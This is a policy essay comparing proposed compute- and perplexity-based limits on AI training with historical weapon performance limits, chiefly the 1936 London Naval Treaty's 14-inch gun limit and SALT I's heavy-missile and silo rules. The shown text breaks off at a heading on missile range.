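# Limits on AI capability and algorithmic efficiency, and the weapon performance limits they resemble

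## What a performance limit is, and why some want one for AI

A performance limit is a rule that caps what a system can do, or caps a design parameter that governs what it can do, without limiting how many anyone may build. Arms control has used such rules for at least a century, and writers on the subject distinguish quantitative from qualitative agreements. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes quantitative agreements as caps on how many weapons of some type a country may produce, store or deploy, and qualitative agreements as bans on certain types or aspects of weapons. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Disarmament* classes rules on weapons design as qualitative, and performance limits belong in that category.

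The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 contained both kinds of rule. It capped the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It also barred capital ships above 35,000 tons and capital-ship guns above 16 inches in calibre. The total worked roughly as a limit on number, since 525,000 tons comes to fifteen ships of the largest legal size. The gun rule applied to every capital ship, however many a navy had.

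The 35,000-ton rule was a looser sort of performance limit. A ship's guns, armour and engines all had to fit within the tonnage, so the cap restrained fighting power in general. But a designer with lighter engines could build a better ship of the same tonnage. Governments that have set numerical thresholds for advanced AI have mostly set similar ones, based on the amount of arithmetic used to build a model. Better methods produce a more capable model from the same arithmetic, which is why some people want limits tied more closely to what models can do. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that in November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for common limits based partly on how well models predict text.

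### How a language model is built

ChatGPT and its rivals run on language models, which are very large formulas whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in two stages.

In pretraining, software splits a very large collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. The model takes in a passage and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program checks which token came next and adjusts the model's weights slightly, so that the model would give that token a higher probability another time. It repeats this across the whole collection. The model's average error on this task is called its log-perplexity,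 or cross-entropy loss. The error for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better and a perfect predictor would score zero.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and post-training makes that model useful to people. Developers train it further on narrower sets of examples (fine-tuning), reward it for answers that human raters prefer, teach it to follow instructions and use tools, and find better ways of prompting it. They also run reinforcement learning on tasks that a machine can check, such as arithmetic or coding. The model attempts a task, and the training program strengthens whatever led to a correct result. This method is slow. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that pretraining teaches the model something at every token, while reinforcement learning may need thousands or millions of tokens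 to yield one bit of information.

People disagree about how much each stage contributes. According to the Free Press Journal's summary, Pachocki thinks most of the ability comes from the large predictor, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then bring it out. Anyone who holds that view will naturally want to limit the predictor.

Once a model is in service, every answer takes further computation, called inference. Reasoning models use much more of it per question because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

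### Compute, effective compute and capability

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a 2025 law journal article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares it to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's operations per second to the car's speed. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report on models above 10^26 FLOP. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25.

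Even this simple count can be made in different ways. Most published estimates cover only the final pretraining run and leave out test runs and post-training. Under the EU's AI Act, the count covers all computation used to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. As of 2025, Pistillo and colleagues found no standard for what to include.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a training method needs to reach a given level of performance. Suppose a method from 2023 needed 4 × 10^24 FLOP to reach some level and a newer method gets there with 10^24. The gain is a factor of four. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain:

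effective compute = training compute × (compute the old method needed ÷ compute the new method needs, for the same performance)

A run of 10^25 FLOP with the newer method then counts as 4 × 10^25 FLOP at 2023 efficiency. This resembles adjusting prices for inflation, and some writers have proposed it to keep a fixed threshold from becoming outdated. The difficulty is deciding what counts as "the same performance". A method might cut the compute needed by a factor of four as measured by prediction error and by a factor of ten as measured by a coding test, which would give the same run two values of effective compute. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute, because any calculation has to choose a measure of performance.

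A capability score is a number that summarises a model's results on a set of tests, usually public benchmarks. It seems to be the most direct of these measures, but it has problems. Test questions may leak into the training data, small changes in a prompt's wording can change the result, and it is much easier to show by testing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one.

All of these are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what a rule is meant to limit. Usually that is the danger that AI will help with weapons or cyberattacks, or that humans will lose control of it.

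The number in a rule can be a trigger or a hard cap. A trigger is a level above which extra duties apply, such as reports, tests or safeguards, as in Biden's order. A hard cap is a level that nobody may exceed. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for AI treaties and found both triggers and caps, sometimes in the same document. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty reserves models above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and forbids anyone to exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose to start regulating at 10^21 FLOP. Both starting thresholds are low enough that GPT-3, released in 2020, would have been above them.

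### Why compute became the usual yardstick

Compute can be counted, so any two training runs can be compared on the same scale, whatever chips and software they used. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing. Scholefield and colleagues review several alternatives from the literature that are harder to use: the design of the model is hard to quantify, the quality of training data has no standard measure, and the number of weights tends to follow training compute but is harder to monitor.

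Developers also know the figure in advance, because they set the size of the model and the amount of data, and reserve the machines, before a large run starts. A regulator can therefore ask for security measures or an approval before the model exists. Prediction error and capability scores can't be measured that early, because they require at least a partly trained model. Forecasts from smaller runs may help, but they can be wrong.

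The operations also require physical hardware. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strong restrictions on AI, that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, and that a few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Running the finished model may take only a single cluster of a few such chips. Barnett also argues that once a model exists, no state could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. That is a reason to apply a limit before training, which limiting compute makes possible.

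Fairness is another reason to set the limit high. Large training runs are expensive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million. A high limit therefore doesn't affect universities and small firms, at least while computing stays expensive.

This matters largely because compute is connected to ability. Researchers have found that models improve fairly regularly as compute, data and model size grow together, a pattern described by scaling laws. But this regularity holds for average performance, and particular abilities can appear abruptly.

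### The complaint against it

As algorithms improve, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to estimates Barnett collects. Even at the low end, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP would need about a tenth of that after two years. A fixed compute limit therefore allows increasingly capable models over time.

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 newsletter essay, puts the complaint most sharply. It argues that banking law can sort banks by size because banks want to grow. Compute, however, is a cost that firms already want to cut, and a compute threshold gives them one more reason to cut it. The essay also argues that if regulators raise the threshold to keep pace with the frontier, it will catch only the largest firms, while smaller ones soon reach the same ability below it. If regulators leave it alone, cheaper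 chips will bring much of the industry over it.

The essay's evidence of efficiency is a model from the company Cohere that beat the original GPT-4 with roughly one-eighteenth as many weights, but the number of weights is not a measure of training compute. The incentive to use less compute also did not shrink the largest training runs in the period when the essay appeared. Pistillo and colleagues cite a growth rate of four to five times a year in the compute behind leading models from 2010 to May 2024, which suggests that the biggest developers used efficiency gains to train bigger models. The argument fits the firms behind them much better. The essay also doesn't consider lowering the compute limit as methods improve, which would keep dangerous abilities covered but catch more and more developers.

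The other half of the complaint is about post-training. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pretraining, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, so even under a law that counts it, as the EU's does, a model can get noticeably better while its compute total barely changes. Reinforcement learning uses more. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* found that compute for this sort of post-training had grown much faster than compute for pretraining, too fast to continue for long. According to the same piece, OpenAI's GPT-5 needed less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, so a regulator ranking the two by compute would have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

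OpenAI's own figures also support this. The company published its models' prediction errors in November 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi saw little difference between the errors of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. He also reports a concern that a change in how the company splits text into tokens may have distorted the curve, so it is uncertain exactly how flat the curve is. If he is right, the case for measuring capability by prediction error is weakened as much as the case for measuring it by compute.

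A developer can raise a model's ability at inference, without more training, by letting it think for longer or by having it try many times and keeping the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing rules, found that every regime bases its duties on training compute and none bases any on inference.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. Pistillo and colleagues treat a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". It identifies, early and with little effort, the few models that should be examined closely through tests. In the EU, the European Commission can also place a model under the stricter duties when its compute falls below the threshold. If the threshold misclassifies a model, the result is some needless paperwork or a model that officials have to identify by other means.

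*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) advises against starting with tests, because tests look for dangers somebody has already thought of, and part of the worry about new models is the dangers nobody has. It would keep a compute threshold and use a broad set of tests to adjust it. When a model reached a known level of performance with less compute than the previous best, the threshold would be lowered. The paper admits that nobody has yet worked out which tests to use.

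The filter argument is a good one for triggers but much weaker for hard caps, because no later check catches what a cap misses. Barnett's plan includes a cap, which he says can work only if advanced models still need large clusters that inspectors can monitor and any model that a developer can train below the cap is harmless. Better algorithms make both conditions harder to meet, so his plan restricts research that would make training more efficient, as well as training itself.

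### Four questions for any limit

The effect of a limit on a gun, a missile or a model depends a good deal on which parameter it restricts. Calibre is a property of the gun itself, and a bigger shell does more damage, whereas training compute describes how a model was made and is only indirectly related to what the model can do. The less directly the parameter relates to the capability people fear, the more that capability can improve without breaking the rule.

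Somebody then has to measure it by a method that the others accept. Pachocki's proposal did not specify what safety milestone would allow developers to go past the limit, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Measurements are also hard to compare between companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic, a rival developer, cuts text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. That lowers the average error per token, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than they are.

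The number will also need revising, and the procedure for revising it matters as much as the starting value. The EU lets the Commission change its threshold without a full new law. Under the treaty Miotti and Wasil propose, the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review theirs. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers on compute policy, have suggested a review every couple of months, which few treaties could manage.

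Finally, builders who come near a limit may stop short of it, or press right up against it and look for gains in whatever the rule doesn't restrict. They may also comply only on paper. Pistillo and colleagues mention that a company might find "creative ways" to account for its compute, and they mention a suggestion that one could train several models below the threshold and combine their outputs. Economists use the name Goodhart's law for the general problem that a measure loses its value once people start aiming at it.

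## The 14-inch gun limit in the 1936 London Naval Treaty

In March 1936 the United States, France, Britain and several British dominions signed a treaty in London that would have cut the largest gun a new battleship could carry from 16 inches to 14. The cut never took effect because it required the agreement of two countries that had not signed, and one of them, Japan, refused. By July 1937 the United States had announced 16-inch guns for its next two battleships.

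The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930, both due to lapse at the end of 1936, limited how many ships a navy could have and what types it could build. In *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936), Davis, the head of the American delegation, told a Senate committee that only Britain and the United States had been willing to renew the old ratios. Japan wanted a "common upper limit", the same total for each of the three largest navies, instead of a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. Davis thought Japan had less to defend, so equal totals would in practice have made its fleet the strongest. Japan walked out of the conference on 15 January 1936. Italy, then under League of Nations sanctions for invading Abyssinia, didn't sign either. The remaining powers were able to agree on limits on ship types but on almost nothing about numbers.

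Some ministers thought limits on ship types mattered more anyway. In March 1937, Sir Samuel Hoare, First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister responsible for the British navy), told the House of Commons that naval races had often begun when somebody built a new type of ship that made existing fleets obsolete and forced every other navy into a huge replacement programme (*Navy Estimates 1937*, 1937, in Hansard, the official record of British parliamentary debates). He argued that a limit on types would keep such races from starting.

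### Why calibre

Calibre is the inside diameter of a gun's barrel. It is one number, anyone with access to the gun can measure it, and it stays the same until the navy replaces the gun.

Displacement, the weight of a ship, takes much more explaining than calibre. The treaty text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, defines "standard displacement" at length as the weight of the complete ship with its crew, ammunition, food and fresh water, but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. The treaty also defines "month" as thirty days, but it doesn't define calibre, presumably because nobody thought the meaning was open to dispute.

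Shells of the same shape get heavier with the cube of their diameter, so a 16-inch shell should weigh (16/14)³, or about 1.5 times, as much as a 14-inch one. When Winston Churchill, then a backbencher, asked about this in July 1936, Hoare replied that 16-inch guns fired 1.5 times the weight of an equal number of 14-inch guns, and that arming a ship with nine 16-inch guns instead of nine 14-inch guns would cost about £300,000 more (Hansard, 1936). He also pointed out that a 35,000-ton ship could carry more of the smaller guns. Twelve 14-inch guns would fire about nine-tenths of the weight of nine 16-inch guns, so the difference in weight of fire between two ships could be much smaller than the difference between two guns, although the heavier shell would still go through thicker armour.

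That last point made large calibres expensive. A navy that expects to face 16-inch shells needs armour to stop them, a bigger hull to carry the armour, and bigger engines to move the hull. Reducing calibre therefore saved money on the armour, hull and engines as well as the guns. According to the naval history site Navy General Board, Britain pushed for the 14-inch limit largely because of cost, and American naval planners disliked the idea because they distrusted Japan.

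Big guns are also hard to keep secret for long because navies have to test-fire them. In December 1936 the American ambassador in Tokyo, Joseph Grew (1936), reported to Washington that his British colleague had information about Japanese tests of 16-inch and even 18-inch guns, probably on vessels built for the purpose. This warning came well before any ship could have carried such a gun, but it wasn't proof. The American naval attaché had no direct information about the tests and could say only that he thought ships with 16-inch guns were likely.

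### The cruisers that navies built to the limit

By 1936, negotiators had fourteen years' experience of how navies responded to limits on guns and tonnage. The 1922 Washington Treaty restricted the total tonnage of capital ships, so it had to define them. The text, in a copy at the National Library of New Zealand, counted any warship over 10,000 tons, or with a gun over 8 inches, as a capital ship, except for aircraft carriers, which had their own rules. Another article barred other warships above 10,000 tons. Within these limits, each navy could build as many cruisers as it liked.

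The 10,000-ton ship with 8-inch guns soon became the standard cruiser. The designers of Britain's County class, for example, chose an 8-inch gun to comply with the treaty, and the 10,000-ton limit governed how they built the turrets and mountings. Navies favored such ships partly because, by the cube rule, an 8-inch shell weighs about 2.4 times as much as a 6-inch one. An admiral who accepted a smaller cruiser therefore risked meeting a treaty-compliant opponent that had longer range and hit harder. Once one navy built to the limit, the others had a strong reason to follow.

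Britain wanted many small cruisers to patrol its empire's sea routes, and it tried setting an example. Sir Bolton Eyres Monsell, Hoare's predecessor, told the Commons that his government had built small cruisers "in the hope that other nations would follow our lead", as reported in Time's *The Commons*. The United States and Japan kept building large ones, so Britain switched to larger ships too.

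To address this problem, the 1936 treaty barred the parties until 1943 from laying down cruisers above 8,000 tons or with guns above 6.1 inches. According to an American telegram from the negotiations, published by the US State Department, a three-year ban would have let a government put off all its cruiser building and then go back to the large type. Over six years, every navy would have to build some cruisers and would end up committed to the smaller type. The negotiators evidently expected builders to design up to whatever limit was set, and were trying to lower it. This required a concession, because the treaty otherwise limited only types, and the telegram acknowledges that a ban on building a type amounts to a limit on its numbers.

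A similar worry probably explains two minimums in the treaty. Until 1943, it banned building capital ships of the usual kind below 17,500 tons, or any capital ship with main guns smaller than 10 inches. The gap this left between the largest legal cruiser and the smallest legal battleship prevented designers from producing a ship just over the cruiser limit that would outclass every cruiser.

Builders also respond to limits the way Japan did after the 1930 treaty. The Japanese navy planned new ships up to its full allowance in each restricted category and put money into weapons the treaty didn't cover, above all naval aircraft.

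### Article 4 and the ways out of it

Article 4 kept the 35,000-ton limit on capital ships and lowered the limit on their guns to 14 inches. The gun limit would be 16 inches, however, if any party to the Washington Treaty failed to agree to the lower figure before the new treaty came into force, and by 1 April 1937 at the latest.

The Washington powers were the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan. Japan and Italy had not signed in London, so either could undo the cut by failing to agree to it before the deadline. The limit would then rise without any meeting or notice, even if neither country had built a larger gun.

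Other articles allowed departures for other reasons, and they worked quite differently.

| Provision | What sets it off | What the parties may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, proviso | A Washington power has not accepted 14 inches by 1 April 1937 | Mount guns of up to 16 inches, with no further procedure |
| Article 6 | A party believes that another power's cruiser building affects its security | Build cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, after giving notice and reasons |
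| Article 24 | A party goes to war | Suspend any obligation that it believes its defence requires, after giving notice |
| Article 25 | A country outside the treaty authorises, builds or acquires a ship over the limits | Exceed the limits on size and guns, after notice, consultation and a three-month wait |
| Article 26 | Any other change of circumstances that a party believes affects its security | Change its building programme for the year, but stay within the limits |

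Article 25 required a party to state exactly how far it meant to go beyond the limits and why. The parties then had to consult and try to keep any departures to a minimum. If they reached no agreement within three months of the first notice, each could do as it thought necessary until the treaty ended.

Writers use "escalator clause" for both the proviso in Article 4 and Article 25. Later writers often mean the proviso, but people at the time seem mostly to have meant Article 25. A New Zealand newspaper report, Timaru Herald's *Naval Policy* (1938), uses the term for the 1938 tonnage change, which the parties made under Article 25, and the British minister who announced the change called the talks "escalation discussions". Below, "the proviso" means the 1 April condition and "Article 25" means the procedure for ships built by countries outside the treaty.

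No one inspected the ships to check compliance. Each government had to report its building programme every year, including the calibre of the largest gun on each ship, and then send more details at least four months before laying a keel. These included the ship's length, beam, draught, engine power and speed, and the number and calibre of all guns of 3 inches or more. A naval architect could estimate displacement from the dimensions, so a government that understated a ship's tonnage would have had to give false measurements as well. The treaty offered no similar way to check calibre before someone saw the guns.

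### Japan's refusal

British diplomats spent the winter of 1936–37 trying to get Japan to agree to the limit, and were willing to settle for little. The American ambassador in London, Robert Bingham, reported in December that Sir Robert Craigie of the Foreign Office was considering a "semiofficial" assurance, in which Japan would say that it had no plans for guns above 14 inches and promise to warn Britain before taking any steps towards them. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union, which was negotiating its own agreement with Britain, was insisting on 16-inch guns for its first two new battleships, which weakened the case for a universal limit.

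In January 1937 the British prepared a firmer message to Japan. According to a telegram from the American Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, the British ambassador in Tokyo was to say that the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union had all accepted the 14-inch limit, except for the two Soviet ships, and that Japan had to decide whether to be the only country opposed. He was also to ask Japan to do nothing that would oblige others to invoke the escalator clause and bring down the whole system.

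The British delivered their request on 18 January. Japan replied that it opposed a limit on types without a limit on numbers, as Hull (1937) told an American diplomat in Geneva. Japan gave its final refusal on 27 March, five days before the deadline.

Japan had some reason to object to the limit. If two navies must use the same guns, the one with more ships has the advantage, and Japan expected to have fewer ships than the United States. Bigger guns were one of the few ways to make up the difference. In a December 1936 telegram, Grew reported that naval attachés in Tokyo thought Japan might build one or more battleships of up to 50,000 tons with guns of 16 inches or larger. The theory was that such ships could make existing ones obsolete and so give Japan equality in quality. Hoare wanted to prevent this sort of leap, but the chance to make it gave a navy in Japan's position a reason to refuse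 the limit. The Japanese navy minister also told party politicians that month that the navy would keep its construction plans secret, which the treaty's reporting rules would have made impossible.

On 7 April, the Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, told the Commons about the refusal (Hansard, 1937). Reginald Fletcher, an opposition member and former naval officer, suggested that the treaty's value was now "practically nil". Eden replied that he "would not at all assume that".

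On 4 June the State Department made one more attempt, asking all the Washington powers whether they would keep to 14 inches after all. In its telegram, also published by the US State Department, it noted that the lower limit had not taken effect and that the United States now had to choose guns for two battleships already under construction. In a second telegram that evening, Hull (1937) told the embassy in London that the question was meant mainly for Japan. Northern Advocate's *U.S. Again Tries For 14-Inch Gun Limit* (1937) reported that Britain, France and Italy were understood to have answered favourably. Japan refused again, which a Tokyo correspondent in Otago Daily Times' *Gun Calibres* (1937) attributed to the navy's attachment to "the advantages of liberty and secrecy".

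### What Britain and the United States built

Britain had the same legal right as the other signatories to return to 16-inch guns, but its new battleships were too far along for it to do so.

The ships were the King George V class. Their designers had started work on a turret for four 14-inch guns in October 1935, according to Naval Gazing's *The King George V class*, two months before the London conference opened and more than a year before anyone could know how Japan would respond. When they later decided to put two guns instead of four in one of the turrets, to free weight for protection, the new turret threatened to delay the ships by nine months. Moving to a larger calibre would have delayed them by about eighteen months. Hoare told the Commons in March 1937 that Britain had to lay down five battleships at once or risk being "in a dangerous position of relative inferiority" within a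 few years.

Britain laid down the King George V and the Prince of Wales on 1 January 1937, two weeks after Grew's telegram about the 18-inch gun tests, which was based on British information. No treaty limited their guns at the time, because the Washington Treaty had just lapsed and the new treaty still lacked ratifications. Britain stuck to 14 inches because it had designed the ships that way and wanted them quickly. Hoare confirmed this in March, according to *Naval Designs* in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers.

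After Japan's refusal, the decision became unpopular. Papers Past's *Britain's Choice* describes "surprise and anxiety" that British ships would carry 14-inch guns when American and Japanese ships would probably have 16-inch guns. Churchill and Admiral Sir Roger Keyes attacked the policy in the Commons, and the government's spokesman appeared to concede that Britain was considering 16-inch guns for later ships, according to Papers Past's *Sixteen-Inch Guns*. By June 1938 the government had chosen 16-inch guns for the two battleships in that year's programme.

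The Americans had more time and had planned for a change. They first designed the North Carolina class with 14-inch guns that the navy could replace with 16-inch guns through fairly minor modifications. American officials had been considering the change since soon after the treaty. Hansard (1936) records a member of the Commons referring in July 1936 to a statement by the acting Secretary of the Navy that the United States would change to 16 inches because Japan had stayed out. By 14 July 1937, the Americans had officially announced 16-inch guns for the two new ships, according to questions in Hansard (1937).

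The North Carolina class had been armoured against 14-inch shells, so after the change it could not reliably withstand guns like its own. The next class, the South Dakota, had armour against 16-inch shells and still came within 35,000 tons on paper, because its designers shortened the hull. This made the ships cramped. The tonnage ceiling had become a design target, as the cruiser limit had.

The treaty came into force only after these events, so the 14-inch limit was never binding. Every signatory had to ratify the treaty first, and the UK Parliament's register entry, *Treaty between His Majesty in respect of the United Kingdom* (1936), dates France's ratification to 24 June 1937 and those of Canada and Australia to 29 July.

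### Raising the tonnage in 1938

The 35,000-ton ceiling lasted less than a year after that. Time reported that early in 1938 Britain, France and the United States heard that Japan was building 46,000-ton battleships and asked whether this was true. Japan declined to say. It also turned down a British proposal for talks on future limits to tonnage and calibre, according to a government statement in Hansard (1938).

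Britain no longer had a right to information about Japan's ships. A minister explained in June 1937 that the two countries exchanged none, because the older treaties had expired and Japan was outside the new one (Hansard, 1937). Article 25 applied when a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired an oversized ship, but the treaty had no procedure for establishing that this had happened. The three governments acted on reports that Japan would not deny.

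The parties then held the consultation that Article 25 required. Britain wanted a low new ceiling, but the United States didn't want to go below 45,000 tons. In May, Hull told the American ambassador in London to give the British a choice. They could have a limit of 45,000 tons and 16-inch guns, or everyone could accept that the parties had failed to agree and that each had "complete freedom". Hull's message, which has "OK FDR" written in the margin, added that the United States had agreed to any upper limit largely because of British arguments.

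On 30 June 1938 the three powers signed a protocol that set the tonnage ceiling at 45,000 tons and left the 16-inch gun limit unchanged. Alfred Duff Cooper, who had succeeded Hoare, told the Commons that this was higher than his government had wanted but the lowest figure the parties could agree on (Hansard, 1938). He said Britain would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped that other European navies would do the same. Germany signed a similar protocol with Britain that day, and the Soviet Union did so soon afterwards. Italy joined the main protocol in December (UK Parliament, *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936*, 1938).

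Japan later armed its battleships Yamato and Musashi with 18.1-inch guns. By the cube rule, an 18.1-inch shell weighs about 1.4 times as much as a 16-inch shell and more than twice as much as a 14-inch one. The ships also displaced well over 45,000 tons. The revised limits were still too low to match the ships that had prompted the revision, and the parties didn't know it.

Britain renounced the treaty in September 1939, as war began. The treaty should have run until the end of 1942.

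### Did the proviso protect the signatories or sink the limit?

One can read the proviso as a protection. American planners expected Japan to stay out, and the United States probably would not have accepted 14 inches without some assurance that it could return to 16. Davis argued more generally to the Senate committee that Japan had denounced the Washington Treaty because it was rigid, so a more flexible treaty might last longer. Some of the record supports him. After Japan's refusal, the signatories still ratified the treaty, exchanged information about their ships, and had a 16-inch limit. Germany, the Soviet Union and Italy all accepted the limits of 1938 in one form or another. This also supports Eden's view that the treaty was worth something, at least for two years.

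The British case also shows what a country risks when it observes a limit that others don't. The treaty's protection against that risk, the right to return to 16-inch guns, helped only navies that could wait until April 1937 to choose their guns. The United States could wait, and its design would take either calibre. Britain had to start its turrets in 1935, so the right was of almost no use to it.

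The other reading is that the proviso gave a veto to a country that had already left. Japan could end the 14-inch limit for everybody by declining to agree to it, without disclosing a ship or giving a reason. It lost nothing by refusing, since the signatories were offering only a limit that it didn't want. With no intermediate limit to fall back on, the calibre went straight back to the 1922 figure, although by Britain's count in January six of the seven large naval powers had agreed to 14 inches, with an exception for two Soviet ships.

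If the drafters had left out the proviso and relied on Article 25, the 14-inch limit would have stood until the parties had grounds to believe that an outsider was breaking it, and they acted on such grounds only in early 1938. They would also have had to state how far they meant to go and then negotiate. The 1938 talks on tonnage suggest that such bargaining could produce a new ceiling, even though the Americans were ready to do without one. However, reports of 18-inch gun tests were already circulating in 1936, and the United States might have refused to sign. At best the 14-inch limit would have lasted perhaps a year longer, which would have mattered somewhat because the Americans chose the guns for the North Carolina class during that year.

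Historians of the period put more weight on the politics than on the drafting. In his doctoral thesis, *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, Andrade concludes that the naval treaties generally improved American security, but that disarmament conferences succeed less often when the participants have more fundamental quarrels. Another thesis, by Christopher Hall (1982), dates the end of naval limitation to 1936, before the proviso had come into play. On that view, once Japan had left the conference, no wording of Article 4 could have kept the 14-inch limit in place for long. This seems mostly right, but the proviso did end the limit sooner than necessary. It took effect because Japan refused to promise to observe the limit, before anyone had shown that Japan was building a larger gun for a ship.

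## Limits on missile size and range

Missiles have no feature as easy to limit as a gun's calibre. Their most important properties are how heavy a load they can carry and how far, and neither can be measured with a ruler. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit the size of missiles by restricting their silos, but this failed to prevent a much larger missile. In 1991 the United Nations Security Council limited the range of Iraq's missiles directly, which led to an argument about what a missile's range is.

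### Heavy missiles in SALT I

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972, after the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). It mainly limited the number of launchers. For five years, neither country could start building more fixed land launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Both could still replace the missiles in their existing launchers, so without a further rule the Soviet Union could have put a heavy missile in every silo. Article II, as given in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), therefore barred both countries from converting launchers for "light" ICBMs, or for types deployed before 1964, into launchers for modern "heavy" ones.

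The Americans had in mind the SS-9, which a summary published by the Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes as the largest and most powerful Soviet missile of the time. They worried about its throw-weight, the total weight of warheads, equipment for aiming and releasing them, and decoys that a missile can send towards its targets. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* notes that Americans saw the huge throw-weight of some Soviet missiles as a possible threat to their own land-based forces. More throw-weight allows a bigger warhead or more warheads. More warheads were the greater worry, because the agreement limited launchers but not warheads.

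Article II depended on the word "heavy", which the agreement didn't define. The Americans wanted a common definition, but the Soviet delegation wouldn't agree to one. In a message from the negotiations, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the Americans had already predicted that the two sides would probably agree on a statement about silo dimensions and that the United States would define "heavy" in a statement of its own. The American delegation had its wording ready by 23 May, according to a telegram also published by the Office of the Historian. On the day of the signing, it announced that the United States would count as heavy any ICBM with a volume "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then in service on either side, and that it expected the Soviet side to take this into account.

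The two sides did agree not to "significantly" increase the dimensions of their silos when they modernised them. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations*, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, offers "substantially" as a concession. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, objects that Gromyko had said "significantly" the day before and that Washington had just approved it. The final text used "significantly". Gerard Smith, the head of the American delegation, then stated that this meant an increase of no more than 10 to 15 per cent, and his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, confirmed it.

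### Why silo size was a poor proxy

The agreement barred deliberate concealment and left each country to check on the other by "national technical means", mostly satellites. Limiting silos made sense for verification because a satellite could photograph a silo while workers were rebuilding it but couldn't weigh the missile they later lowered into it.

The 15 per cent figure was ambiguous because it could apply to a silo's depth, its diameter or both. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so a 15 per cent increase in depth adds 15 per cent to its volume, the same increase in diameter adds 32 per cent (1.15² = 1.32), and both together add 52 per cent (1.15³ = 1.52). Negotiators resolved this in the next treaty, SALT II, completed in 1979. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, as published by the American Presidency Project, barred each side from increasing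 a silo's original internal volume by more than 32 per cent, but let it choose whether to widen or deepen the silo.

Even an exact limit on silo volume only sets an outer bound on the missile. Silos had empty space around the missile, partly so that exhaust gases could escape when the engines lit. A designer who needs less of that space, for example because compressed gas pushes the missile out before its engines start, can fit a wider missile into the same silo. Widening a missile from 2 metres to 2.4 metres in a 3-metre-wide silo increases its volume by 44 per cent if its length stays the same. Better propellant or a lighter structure will also raise throw-weight without changing the size of the missile or the silo.

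The Soviet Union later replaced many of its light SS-11 missiles with the much larger SS-19, which was heavy by the American definition. The United States had relied on the Soviet Union to follow that definition, but the Soviet Union had carefully avoided accepting it. One country's statement can't bind another, so the replacement didn't break Article II.

The two sides took years to agree on what counted as a heavy ICBM. A paper held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library lists the definition among the issues still unresolved in late 1975. SALT II finally defined a heavy ICBM by launch weight and throw-weight, which are much closer to what the Americans feared than volume is. It set the threshold at the heaviest light missile then deployed, the SS-19. The Americans had wanted to keep that missile out, but it was already deployed when the definition was agreed, and the treaty allowed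 it as a light missile.

The conversion ban probably still had some value. Nobody disputed that the SS-9 was heavy, so the Soviet Union could not put missiles of that class into its other silos. But the agreement set no numerical limit between the sizes of the SS-11 and the SS-9, so the ban could not stop missiles from growing within that wide gap.

### What a missile's range depends on

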